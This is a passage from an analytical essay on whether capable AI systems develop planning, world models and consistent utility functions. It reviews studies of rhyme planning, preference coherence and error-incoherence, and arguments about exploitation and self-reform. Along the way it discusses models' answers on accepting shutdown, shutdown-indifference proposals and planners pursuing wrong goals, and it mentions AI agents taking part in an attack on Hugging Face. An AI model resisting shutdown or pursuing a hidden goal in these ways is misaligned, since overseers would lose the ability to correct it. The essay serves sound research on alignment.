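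In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), Ma and Rui examined the openly available Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 model families. In all three, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and the signal was stronger in larger models. But replacing the activity there showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. The other models apparently did not use the information they carried about the rhyme, so the probe results alone would have been misleading.

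*What's the plan?* reports that pushing many models' activity in a chosen direction can change their rhymes or their answers to questions. This need not conflict with Ma and Rui's result, because an artificial push may be stronger than any signal the model produces itself. Such a push can show that a model can follow a plan even if it doesn't normally make one.

### Why capable agents need a world model

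A planner has to predict the results of its actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, at least implicitly. They define a world model as an approximation of the probability of each possible next state after each action in each state.

Their theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences. The theorem also assumes that, for every such goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

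In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals that can't both be met. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. We could ask a robot to pull the lever 100 times and let it choose between two targets: the door opens at most 20 times, or it opens more than 20 times. A competent robot will choose the more likely target. If we repeat this with other numbers in place of 20 and the robot's choice switches at about 30, we can infer from its choices alone that the lever probably works about 30% of the time.

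If the true probability is P, the error in an estimate obtained this way is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a probability of 30% and an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the error is at most about 7 percentage points if the agent can handle goals with 101 steps, and at most about 0.7 points if it can handle goals with 10,001 steps. An agent that achieves long and complicated goals must therefore have learned a lot about how its world works.

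However, an agent that only ever has to bring about something in the next step needs no world model, and other agents can be badly wrong about rare events. In a small experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from their behaviour. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

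Richens and colleagues stress that they proved that the agent has a world model, not that it uses the model to plan. A huge table with a good response to every goal would satisfy the theorem. One could work out the probabilities from the table, although using the table involves no prediction.

A world model is also not a utility function. The household robot's model might include that collecting litter in the kitchen will wake the baby next door, but not whether that matters. The robot could use the same model to tidy the kitchen and to keep the nursery quiet. The theorem assumes that goals come from outside the agent and change with each request, so we can't use it to predict what an agent would pursue if nobody gave it a goal. Richens and colleagues also don't assume that agents satisfy the axioms of expected utility, which they say current agents violate.

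### Planning in writing

Millidge, like Vendrov, doubted that a powerful planner would form within a single run of a network. Some commenters thought he was too confident, since nobody knows exactly what a planner requires. But he pointed out that a planner could form across several runs of a language model. He thought models that reason step by step when prompted had a very basic ability to plan. One commenter noticed that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes in unfamiliar programs if it wrote a plan first.

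Developers then began training this kind of reasoning with reinforcement learning. If a developer rewards a model for correct final answers, training strengthens whatever written reasoning tends to lead to them. That can include trying one approach, finding a mistake and switching to another. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported such self-correction in DeepSeek-R1, a model whose reasoning came mainly from reinforcement learning. Bush and colleagues compare this self-correction to how their Sokoban agent revised its plans.

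A model that writes down several options, predicts what each would lead to and acts on the comparison is planning, whatever happens within each run. It can also plan for a new goal that the user states in the request. During the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents tried several approaches over several days, which would be hard to explain by stored responses alone.

The evidence that models plan in writing is still less direct than the evidence from Sokoban. Bush and colleagues note that most research on reasoning in neural networks has studied their behaviour rather than their internals. A model may write out a comparison after something else has already settled its choice. Researchers could test this by editing the written plan halfway through and checking whether the model follows the edited version, much as Bush and colleagues did with their arrows.

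Planning that a model writes out can also become amortised. If developers train the model on the answers it reached by long reasoning, it may learn to give similar answers straight away, much as AlphaZero's network learns from the planner its programmers wrote.

### Planning without one fixed goal

The Sokoban agent is the clearest case of a network that learned to plan, because it forms routes, revises them and acts on them. Leela looks ahead in difficult positions, and Cruz's results suggest that it considers alternatives. Some language models plan a few words ahead within a run, and reasoning models can plan much further ahead by writing out their reasoning. The gambling networks and Ruoss's chess program perform very well, but that doesn't show whether they plan internally.

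None of these results shows a network pursuing one fixed goal across different contexts. The Sokoban agent always tries to get boxes onto targets, and Leela always tries to win, but their training never rewarded anything else, so it could not have given them different goals for different situations. Language models work in many contexts, but in these studies they planned towards goals that came from the text, such as a rhyme in a poem.

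To find a fixed goal in a network, researchers would have to identify the goal its plans serve, alter that goal, and see the same change in unrelated tasks. Bush and colleagues altered an agent's planned routes, but the agent still used them to get its boxes onto the targets.

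## Do preferences become more consistent as models grow?

In 2023 DragonGod asked for examples of systems that become more coherent as developers make them larger or train them for longer. Two teams have since looked for something like this in language models. One found that larger models have more consistent preferences, and the other found that when capable models fail, they often fail differently each time, especially on long tasks. Both findings can be true of the same model despite seeming to conflict, and neither establishes whether that model has one fixed utility function.

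### A bell curve for every outcome

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested the preferences of 18 openly available language models and five proprietary ones over 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers described two outcomes at a time and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the outcomes.

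Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers describe each outcome's utility by a bell curve instead of a single number. The curve for an outcome x has a mean, μ(x), and a standard deviation, σ(x). Each time the model answers, it is as if it drew a number from each outcome's curve and picked the outcome with the higher number. The chance that it picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

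where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and a horse has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The means differ by 0.8 and the square root is 1, so the model should pick the kayak 79% of the time. If it actually picks the kayak more often than that, the computer moves the curves further apart or makes them narrower.

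Some pair of curves will fit any single pair of outcomes, so the curves have to be tested on answers the computer did not use to fit them. If a parrot has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the curves predict that the model will choose it over the kayak 83% of the time and over the horse 95% of the time. If the model usually chose the horse over the parrot, its preferences would form a circle, and no set of bell curves could fit all three pairs. Mazeika and colleagues found that the curves predicted larger models' answers more accurately.

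Circular preferences also became rarer. Three outcomes make three pairs, and two of the eight possible sets of choices are circular, so a model that answered at random would produce a circle 25% of the time. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time.

This is a big change, but a system can avoid circular preferences without having anything we would call values. A program that always picked the outcome with the shorter description would never have circular preferences, and a utility function would describe its choices perfectly. The tests with gambles are harder to pass by accident.

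### Gambles and means to an end

Mazeika and colleagues offered the models lotteries alongside ordinary outcomes and checked whether each lottery's utility matched the average utility of its possible results. Suppose the fitted utilities are 1 for receiving $100 and −1 for receiving nothing. A coin flip between the two should then have a utility of 0, so if the model's choices put it at 0.3, the error is 0.3. The average error shrank as models became more capable.

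Von Neumann and Morgenstern used lotteries to measure the distances between utilities, so for any agent that satisfies the axioms, a lottery's utility equals the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues instead get the distances from how often a model's answers vary. Their method doesn't guarantee this equality, so it is informative that it roughly holds in larger models.

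A model might have learned from textbooks to calculate an average when a question includes "50% chance". The researchers therefore also used uncertain events without stated probabilities. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the utilities of particular candidates winning, weighted by how likely each was. More capable models again had smaller errors, with a correlation of about −0.68 between error and score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

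Another test checked whether models value a means according to the ends it is likely to lead to. The researchers wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two endings. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, a starting point that leads to the good ending 70% of the time should be worth 0.7. Larger models came closer to this pattern. The pattern fitted much worse when the researchers assumed unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely, so the fit seems to reflect what the models know about the world.

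Finally, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many paintings, but the models still often named something else.

### What the questions leave out

Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, and larger models were more decisive. But the models had to answer "A" or "B", so they could not reply that they had no view. When models had no clear preference, they often chose the same letter whatever it stood for. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, though it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference,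 and counting such answers as a 50–50 preference did make the curves' predictions more accurate.

But indifference is different from having no view, as Wentworth's pizza example showed. Adding a few dollars would make an indifferent agent take the money. If GPT-4o still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, while preferring $3,100 to $3,000, its preferences would be incomplete. The bell curves obscure this distinction because they represent any split close to 50–50 as two outcomes of similar value.

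The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini also hardly changed when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into seven languages, reworded them, added typing errors and replaced the labels "A" and "B". This answers the worry that the preferences are accidents of wording. It doesn't test whether they depend on context in shard theory's sense, because the situation in the question stayed the same. The household robot, for example, could give the same answer about the kitchen in Arabic and in French, and still care about something else in the nursery.

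The study itself contains signs that a model's apparent preferences depend on how it is asked. GPT-4o's choices between pairs implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny favouring any country's people when asked outright, and they take the choices between pairs to reveal its underlying values. One could also say that the model responds one way to comparisons and another way to questions about equality, and that neither response reflects its real preference more than the other.

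The results on delayed rewards also fit poorly with the idea that larger models are becoming ideal maximisers. The more capable the models were, the more closely their valuations of future money followed a hyperbolic curve. One such curve divides an amount by 1 + 0.1 × the number of months until it arrives. On this curve, $1,000 now beats $1,500 in six months, which is worth only $938. But if both payments are delayed by another 24 months, the $1,500 is worth $375 and the $1,000 only $294. An agent that reapplied this curve at each decision would plan to wait for the larger sum, then change its mind after two years and take the smaller one. An agent with a fixed utility function would not reverse its plan merely because time had passed.

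The main limitation is that all of this evidence comes from answers to hypothetical questions. A language model can't receive the kayak it chooses or save the painting it says it would save. The painting question compares one kind of statement with another, so it doesn't show that the fitted utilities would predict what an agent does with real files or money.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities become more alike as the models grow, which they attribute to overlapping training text. Larger models may be better at reproducing a ranking that is common in that text. Such a ranking could still guide a model's actions, but a model could also reproduce it accurately and rarely act on it. The researchers could predict the utilities from activity inside the networks, more successfully in larger models. As with the probes for planned rhymes, this shows that the networks contain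 the information, but not that the models act on it.

### How much of the error is random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail. They wanted to know whether a model that does the wrong thing does the same wrong thing every time, as it might if it had the wrong goal. They split a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one another:

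Error = Bias² + Variance.

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes are purely random.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question ten times, and the correct answer is A. It picks A six times, B three times and C once. Under the Brier score, one of the formulas Hägele and colleagues use, a correct answer has an error of 0 and a wrong answer has an error of 2, so the average error is 0.8. The model's average answer is 60% A, 30% B and 10% C. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The remaining 0.54 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.54/0.8, or about 68%.

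| Ten answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| A six times, B three times, C once | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 68% |
| A once, B nine times | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |

The model that is right nine times out of ten has the highest error-incoherence. If a model always gives either the right answer to a question or the same wrong one, its error-incoherence on that question equals the share of answers it gets right. The measure describes the few errors that remain but doesn't count them.

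### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested leading models from the summer of 2025, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. They also tested several sizes of Qwen3, an open model. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automatic tests check the result. On SWE-bench, a model has high bias if it fails the same tests in every attempt and high variance if it fails different tests each time.

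On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones but had much higher error-incoherence. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect, and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

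The safety questions asked models, for example, whether they would object to being shut down. Error-incoherence generally rose with longer reasoning here too. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 kept switching between the two answers to a question about being disconnected. Without multiple-choice options, the models' written answers also tended to vary more in meaning after longer reasoning.

Averaging several attempts reduces error-incoherence. In the example above, averaging groups of ten independent answers would cut the variance from 0.54 to 0.054 and leave the bias unchanged, so error-incoherence would fall from 68% to 17%. Hägele and colleagues confirmed with o4-mini that variance falls in this way. But once an agent has deleted a file or sent an email, it can't average that action with other attempts.

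The results for model size were less clear. As Qwen3 models grew, they made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy. Mistakes in the answer key could contribute to the result for easy questions, since a good model would give the same correct answer every time and be marked wrong each time. Hägele and colleagues assume there are no such mistakes.

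Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Each network then took 2,048 steps by itself from each of 4,096 starting points. Bias measures how far the average finishing point is from the bottom, and variance measures how widely the finishing points scatter. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they became reliable at pursuing it. However, the networks were trained on only one objective, so they had little opportunity to become competent at pursuing a wrong one.

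### The survey behind the hot mess theory

The paper's name comes from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who also co-wrote the paper. The pattern he found among living things, described earlier, also appeared among AI models and among human organisations. Five people ranked intelligence and six others ranked coherence. He did not tell any of them his hypothesis.

The people who ranked intelligence largely agreed with one another, but those who ranked coherence often disagreed. This may be partly because they were asked to judge both how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. Someone with ten unrelated hobbies does badly on the first measure but may do well on the second. Sohl-Dickstein also suggests that people may find clever animals incoherent because they don't understand what they are doing, so a crow might be as coherent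 as a sea anemone but have plans that are harder to follow.

Even if the ranking is right, it isn't very reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein notes that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its capability multiplied by the share of that capability it uses coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that uses 90% of it coherently achieves 9, while one with a capability of 100 that uses only 30% achieves 30. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* therefore proposes asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings. A critic in the discussion of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* thought the argument assumed that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is also more coherent, but people can harm ants without needing to be more coherent than them.

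### Critics of the hot mess paper

The most detailed criticism came from a LessWrong writer, RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. RobertM argued that the paper used "incoherence" in a narrow technical sense but drew conclusions that depend on the ordinary meaning. A model that was almost never wrong could have an error-incoherence above 99% and still have dangerous goals. RobertM also thought the paper exaggerated the effect of model size. For example, larger versions of the open model Gemma 3 made more consistent errors on a set of general knowledge questions in four of the five difficulty groups.

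One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and that the paper had measured only whether errors are consistent from one attempt to another. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for parts of the accompanying blog post, which he called sloppy, but defended the paper. He pointed out that more intelligent systems were more incoherent in two of its three kinds of evidence on intelligence, the survey and the small networks. The third kind came from language models and gave mixed results, and it is surely the most relevant. The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and calls the effect of long tasks the most robust finding.

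Critics have also offered other explanations for that effect. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one. The difference between short and long attempts might then reflect the questions rather than the models. This would weaken the hot mess paper's explanation, but people who rely on models for long tasks would still face unpredictable errors. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and would need different fixes.

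A commenter on RobertM's post objected that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors makes each move a third of the time, and a measure that treated one move as correct would count this as noise. The objection doesn't affect the results on GPQA, where each question has one right answer, but it does affect attempts to extend the measure to agents that negotiate or compete.

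Another commenter defended the paper's relevance. Suppose training produces a powerful planner with the wrong goal. Such a planner would usually know which action serves its goal best and take that action every time, so its failures should be consistent. If a capable model's failures are mostly random, that is some evidence against a planner of this kind. I find this persuasive in principle

The tests were unlikely to reveal a model pursuing a wrong goal, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers and did not think that training had rewarded the wrong thing on them. They warn that where developers do reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

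### Steady preferences and erratic work

A model's preferences can become more consistent while its remaining errors stay erratic. In the same way, an accountant may always prefer tea to coffee and still get a different wrong total each time she adds up a long column of figures. Mazeika and colleagues measured something like her preference between drinks, and Hägele and colleagues measured something like her arithmetic.

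Task length explains part of the difference. A model with a 1% chance of making an error at each step will answer a one-step question reliably. Over 100 steps, it has a 63% chance of making at least one error, and the error may come at a different step on each attempt.

The two methods can also describe the same answers differently, because Mazeika and colleagues average out the variation that Hägele and colleagues set out to measure. Suppose a model is asked 30 times whether it would accept being disconnected, and says yes 15 times and no 15 times. The bell curves would give the two options equal means, which is a perfectly consistent set of preferences. If "yes" is the correct answer, the Brier score gives an error-incoherence of 50%.

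### The weights or a single run

Developers can start thousands of runs from one set of weights, each with its own instructions and its own record of what it has done. Preferences could be consistent across all these runs, so that every run pursues the same thing, or only within each run.

One of Mazeika and colleagues' checks suggests that the same weights can support many different sets of preferences. When they told a model to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A model can play a role without having that role's preferences. But the helpful assistant that normally answers is also a role that developers train models to play, so its preferences may not belong to the weights in any deeper sense than the politicians' do.

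Long tasks require consistency within a run. An agent that spends a month building a database must keep working towards the database, or it will never finish. A commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that AI companies are trying to build agents that can complete such tasks. If the companies succeed, that wouldn't show that an agent has the same underlying goal in its next run, when it is given a different task.

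Error-incoherence compares separate attempts, so it doesn't measure consistency within a run. If ten agents each pursued a different wrong goal with complete determination, their errors would look random. Sohl-Dickstein thinks such variation would still make AI safer, since the agents would be less likely to work towards the same bad outcome. That seems right for plans that need many copies to cooperate, but one determined agent could do a lot of damage by itself.

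The commenter who defended the paper doubted that agents like these would be stable. If a model chose its goal at random, it might forget the choice and pick another goal the next day. But language models can write down their goals and reread them later, so a run could keep a goal that the weights do not contain.

Mazeika and colleagues tested on a small scale whether preferences drift during a run. They placed questions about seven outcomes at ten points in a long record of software repairs. GPT-4o mini's utilities changed very little, with slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. But the model was only reading unrelated technical material. An agent that works for days meets obstacles, new instructions and chances to do something else, any of which might change what it pursues. The SWE-bench results don't settle whether such changes happen either, because an agent can fail the same tests by losing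 track of its goal or by making a careless mistake.

### A direct test of strong coherence

To test for strong coherence, researchers would have to compare the trade-offs an agent makes in unrelated tasks. They could, for example, have an agent book travel in some runs and rent computing power in others. In both tasks, the agent could spend more of a user's money to save the user time, but nobody would tell it what the user's time was worth. Its choices would show how much it was willing to spend to save an hour. The table gives three possible results.

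| Kind of agent | Price per hour saved, travel | Price per hour saved, computing |
|---|---|---|
| Same trade-off everywhere, applied reliably | $38–42 | $38–42 |
| Same trade-off everywhere, applied erratically | $10–70 | $10–70 |
| Different trade-off in each context | $18–22 | $58–62 |

Repeating one task would distinguish the erratic agent from the other two, which are both reliable within each task. To tell the agent with a single trade-off from the one whose trade-off depends on context, the researchers would have to compare behaviour across the two tasks.

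They would also have to match the tasks on everything that could reasonably affect the value of an hour, such as the user's wealth and deadlines. Otherwise a single utility function could explain different prices. They would have to settle this before seeing the results, as with the definition of a state.

The researchers could use the same test to measure drift by comparing trade-off rates early and late in a long run. Repeating it with different instructions would help to show whether the trade-off came from the model's weights or from the particular run. If the rates in unrelated tasks became more similar as models grew, that would be the kind of example DragonGod requested in 2023.

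## Would agents make themselves or their successors consistent?

Suppose DragonGod is right that search leaves capable systems with context-dependent values. These systems could still become expected utility maximisers later, because a capable system may be able to rewrite itself or build a replacement. DragonGod's second premise is that it would not use this ability to give itself one fixed goal. The main reason to doubt this premise is the exploitation argument. An agent that keeps losing money through its own inconsistency seems to have a good reason to become consistent.

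### Three dollars a round

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied the exploitation argument to AI in 2007, and Yudkowsky later made it well known. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C, and it will pay $1 to swap. The trader then offers B for C and A for B, and the agent pays another dollar each time. It now has A again but $3 less, and the trader can start another round.

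Omohundro considered systems that improve themselves. An AI is software, so it could change itself more easily than a person can, and he expected it to remove any weakness that wasted its resources. He concluded that its choices would come to fit a utility function.

But the three trades show only that circular preferences can lead to losses. An expected utility maximiser must also satisfy the other axioms, and completeness is especially hard to justify with an argument about losses.

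### The egg and the wedding album

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley reviewed the theorems that writers on AI usually cite for the argument and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about agents that satisfy the axioms and does not involve losses. The theorems that do involve losses either concern only an agent's beliefs or assume that its preferences are complete.

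Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and proved a small theorem: if an agent can put a price on every swap and nobody can pump money out of it, its preferences contain no cycles. But an agent that can price every swap already has complete preferences, so Shah and Thornley agreed on the main point, that completeness is an extra assumption.

Thornley's example of incomplete preferences is someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album. The person still can't rank them when a dollar is added to the egg, so they aren't indifferent. Suppose an agent with these preferences has the egg and $10, and knows it will get two offers. It can first swap the egg and the $10 for the album. If it does, it can then swap the album for the egg and $9. Its preferences allow each swap, but if it makes both, it ends up with a dollar less than it started with.

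Thornley suggests that the agent never take an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. When it accepted the album, it turned down the egg and $10. The egg and $9 is worse than that, so it keeps the album. By its own standards, it has suffered no sure loss. It hasn't gone against any preference either, because it never preferred the egg and $9 to the album.

This policy never forces the agent to take something it likes less. Suppose it turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The policy rules out Y, which matters only if the agent prefers Y to Z. But then Z is also worse than X, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

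The proof assumes that preferences aren't circular, so the policy doesn't help the agent that pays $3 a round. After that agent swaps A for C, it wants to swap C for B, but B is worse than the A it turned down. It can follow the policy only by refusing a swap it wants.

An agent that never accepts a sure loss may still miss a sure gain. Suppose the second offer is the egg and $11 instead of the egg and $9. Wentworth's committee, which accepts only swaps it strictly prefers, would refuse to swap for the album and so never get the extra dollar. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule meant to prevent both mistakes by having the agent consider whole plans rather than single trades. Keeping the egg and $10 is a worse plan than making both swaps, so the agent would not choose it.

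A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that under such a rule the agent's preferences still become complete in practice, just at the first step. This is partly right, since an agent that has settled on a plan behaves as if it had ranked everything the plan involves. But copies of the agent could settle on plans that don't fit the same utility function. One might keep the album when it could have the egg and $11, and another might keep the egg and $10 when it could have the album.

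The dispute matters for safety because Thornley hopes developers can train agents to have no preference between being shut down early and late, even when one option becomes slightly better. Such an agent would have little reason to resist shutdown. The proposal would fail if agents with incomplete preferences tended to complete them.

### The costs of consistency

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) suspects that the exploitation argument does work for completeness, at least if the aim is only to predict behaviour. Bales rejects the argument for other reasons. One is that nobody has found a sure loss for agents that break the continuity axiom, such as the person who won't accept any risk of death for more ice cream. She might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of death, and the same to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This is odd, but each penny buys her a lower risk of death.

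Another reason is that organisations under strong competitive pressure stay inconsistent. Suppose that on a company's board of three, Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's ranking is consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies still decide by majority vote, presumably because rivals seldom find a way to exploit such cycles or because voting has other advantages.

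To exploit an agent's inconsistent preferences, somebody has to know what they are, have the right goods to offer, and want to do it. Consistency doesn't protect an agent against ordinary fraud, threats or better-informed traders. Bales also points out that developers could put their effort into something more useful than making an AI consistent, such as teaching it about financial markets. Full consistency would also take a lot of computation. An AI that described the world with only 30 yes-or-no facts would have more than a billion possible states to rank.

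These are good reasons to doubt that training will remove every inconsistency. But the comparison with company boards may be too reassuring. A rival might be able to copy an AI and test a million offers on the copy, which it can't do with a board. Bales raises a similar possibility, that access to an AI's source code might make the AI easier to exploit.

The drawbacks are different when the AI decides whether to make its successor consistent. Bales considers an AI with the circular preferences above. To break the circle, the AI has to reverse or remove one of its preferences, and its successor will then sometimes pay for what the AI now considers a change for the worse. This happens whichever preference the AI reverses.

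| Preference reversed | Successor's ranking, best first | Swap the successor would pay for | Original AI's view of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C | C for A | Prefers C |
| A over B | B, C, A | A for B | Prefers A |
| B over C | C, A, B | B for C | Prefers B |

The AI might still accept this drawback if it expected a trader to lead its successor through the same cycle of trades repeatedly. If it expected only an occasional bad swap, it could leave the preferences alone and stop trading once it noticed that it again had the item it started with.

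### A pressure towards consistency

Bales still accepts the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation pushes AI towards consistency, especially where exploitation is likely. Grace had argued for a similar pressure in 2021 and described three ways it could act: an agent may reform itself, the people or processes that make it may favour consistency, and consistent agents may outcompete others.

Grace's example is an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and later accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for less than the $5 membership offered. As Shah showed, some utility function fits this behaviour. Grace replies that the assistant still has a reason to change if its actual aims are to get good memberships and save money, because it is failing at both.

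Grace thinks an agent that makes itself consistent will usually end up with preferences close to those it started with. For example, an agent that values a red ball at somewhere between 10 and 15 blue balls might settle on 12. It is unlikely to start wanting an exact sequence of trades or twitching like Shah's robot. It will probably pursue much the same things with less waste, and so look more goal-directed.

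Context-dependent values may escape much of this pressure. Grace imagines an agent that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and at 10 on other days. The agent has no conflict to resolve, because it treats a ball on Tuesday as a different thing from a ball on another day. The same is true of the household robot if it cares about tidiness in the kitchen and quiet in the nursery. Any pressure would have to come from outside. An owner who would never pay $13 for a red ball has a reason to change an agent that pays $15 for one because it is Tuesday.

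AI Impacts describes the pressure only as "non-zero", and Grace doesn't claim to know how strong it is. People still make the inconsistent choices that Allais described, despite having had hundreds of thousands of years to become more consistent. Grace also doubts that an inconsistent agent should, by its own standards, always want to reform. Bales's example of a successor illustrates this doubt. Competition and demanding owners could still favour consistency even if the agent didn't want it.

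### Would you take the pill?

DragonGod's case against self-reform rests on an imagined pill that would turn people into expected utility maximisers. In *Is “Strong Coherence” Anti-Natural?*, DragonGod "most emphatically" refuses to take it, arguing that human values are complicated and easy to ruin by leaving something out.

This depends on what the pill does. Almost anybody would refuse a pill that left them caring only about money. But a utility function can give weight to friendship, good food and a quiet life at once. A pill that fixed those weights close to a person's current average would take away much less, though the person would still lose something if they want family to matter more at home than at work. The household robot would lose very little, because one function can cover both of its rooms.

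A commenter asked whether DragonGod would take a pill that increased coherence only a little. DragonGod said no, but was willing to take pills that changed particular values, such as one that reduced a strong sex drive that got in the way of more important aims. The commenter thought such a pill would make DragonGod more coherent, and asked where a long series of them would lead.

Suppose 60% of the pills someone takes make her slightly more consistent and the other 40% make her slightly less so. After 100 pills, there is about a 97% chance that she is more consistent than when she started. She never has to choose consistency for its own sake. She judges each pill by the values the earlier pills left her with, so she could end up as someone she would have refused to become in one step.

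This is a good reply to the argument that because nobody would take the big pill, nobody would arrive at the same place gradually, but it doesn't show that people would arrive there. People mostly want to change values that get in the way of their other values. Once those conflicts are gone, they may want to keep the remaining differences in what they value between contexts, in which case the series of pills would stop well short of one fixed utility function.

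The LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that agents with changeable values could also build separate optimisers with fixed goals and leave themselves as they are. The optimisers could act like laws of nature in the agents' world, using resources efficiently and preventing disasters while the agents went on living and changing their minds. The optimisers' goals could refer to whatever the agents eventually come to value.

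DragonGod thought it would be as bad for such agents to build a maximiser as to become one. Nesov answered that agents may build one even if it is a terrible idea, because a disorganised society can't stop everyone who stands to gain from it. DragonGod's premise is therefore too narrow, since a world of inconsistent agents could come to contain a maximiser even if no system ever turned itself into one.

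### Contracts between parts of an agent

*Why Not Subagents?* describes a motive for an agent to complete its preferences that doesn't depend on a swindler. Both members of the pizza committee described earlier can gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

For example, suppose John's utilities for pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy are 3, 2 and 1, and David's are 2, 1 and 3. The committee is equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy, and then gets one offer, with an 80% chance of pepperoni and a 20% chance of anchovy. They can agree that John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni.

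| Agreement | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | John's average utility | David's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 40% | 50% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| John gives up his; David has a one in four chance of giving up his | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 2.5 |

David would reject the second agreement, because pepperoni offers are common and he would lose most of his anchovy. The third is better for both, because it leaves the chance of anchovy at 50% and turns all the mushroom pizzas into pepperoni.

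A utility function fits the committee's preferences whichever version of the third agreement it gets by chance. If David gives up his veto, the committee can rank all three toppings. If he keeps it, the committee prefers both pepperoni and anchovy to mushroom and won't swap pepperoni for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni, so we can give those two the same utility.

Wentworth and his co-author, David Lorell, argue that this works whenever an agent prefers one option to another but can't rank a third against either. As long as such a gap remains, a further agreement can turn some of the worse option into the better one. Only preferences that fit a utility function leave nothing to gain. Wentworth and Lorell add that the same should hold for financial markets. If a market has no utility function, someone could earn a fee by arranging the contracts that would give it one.

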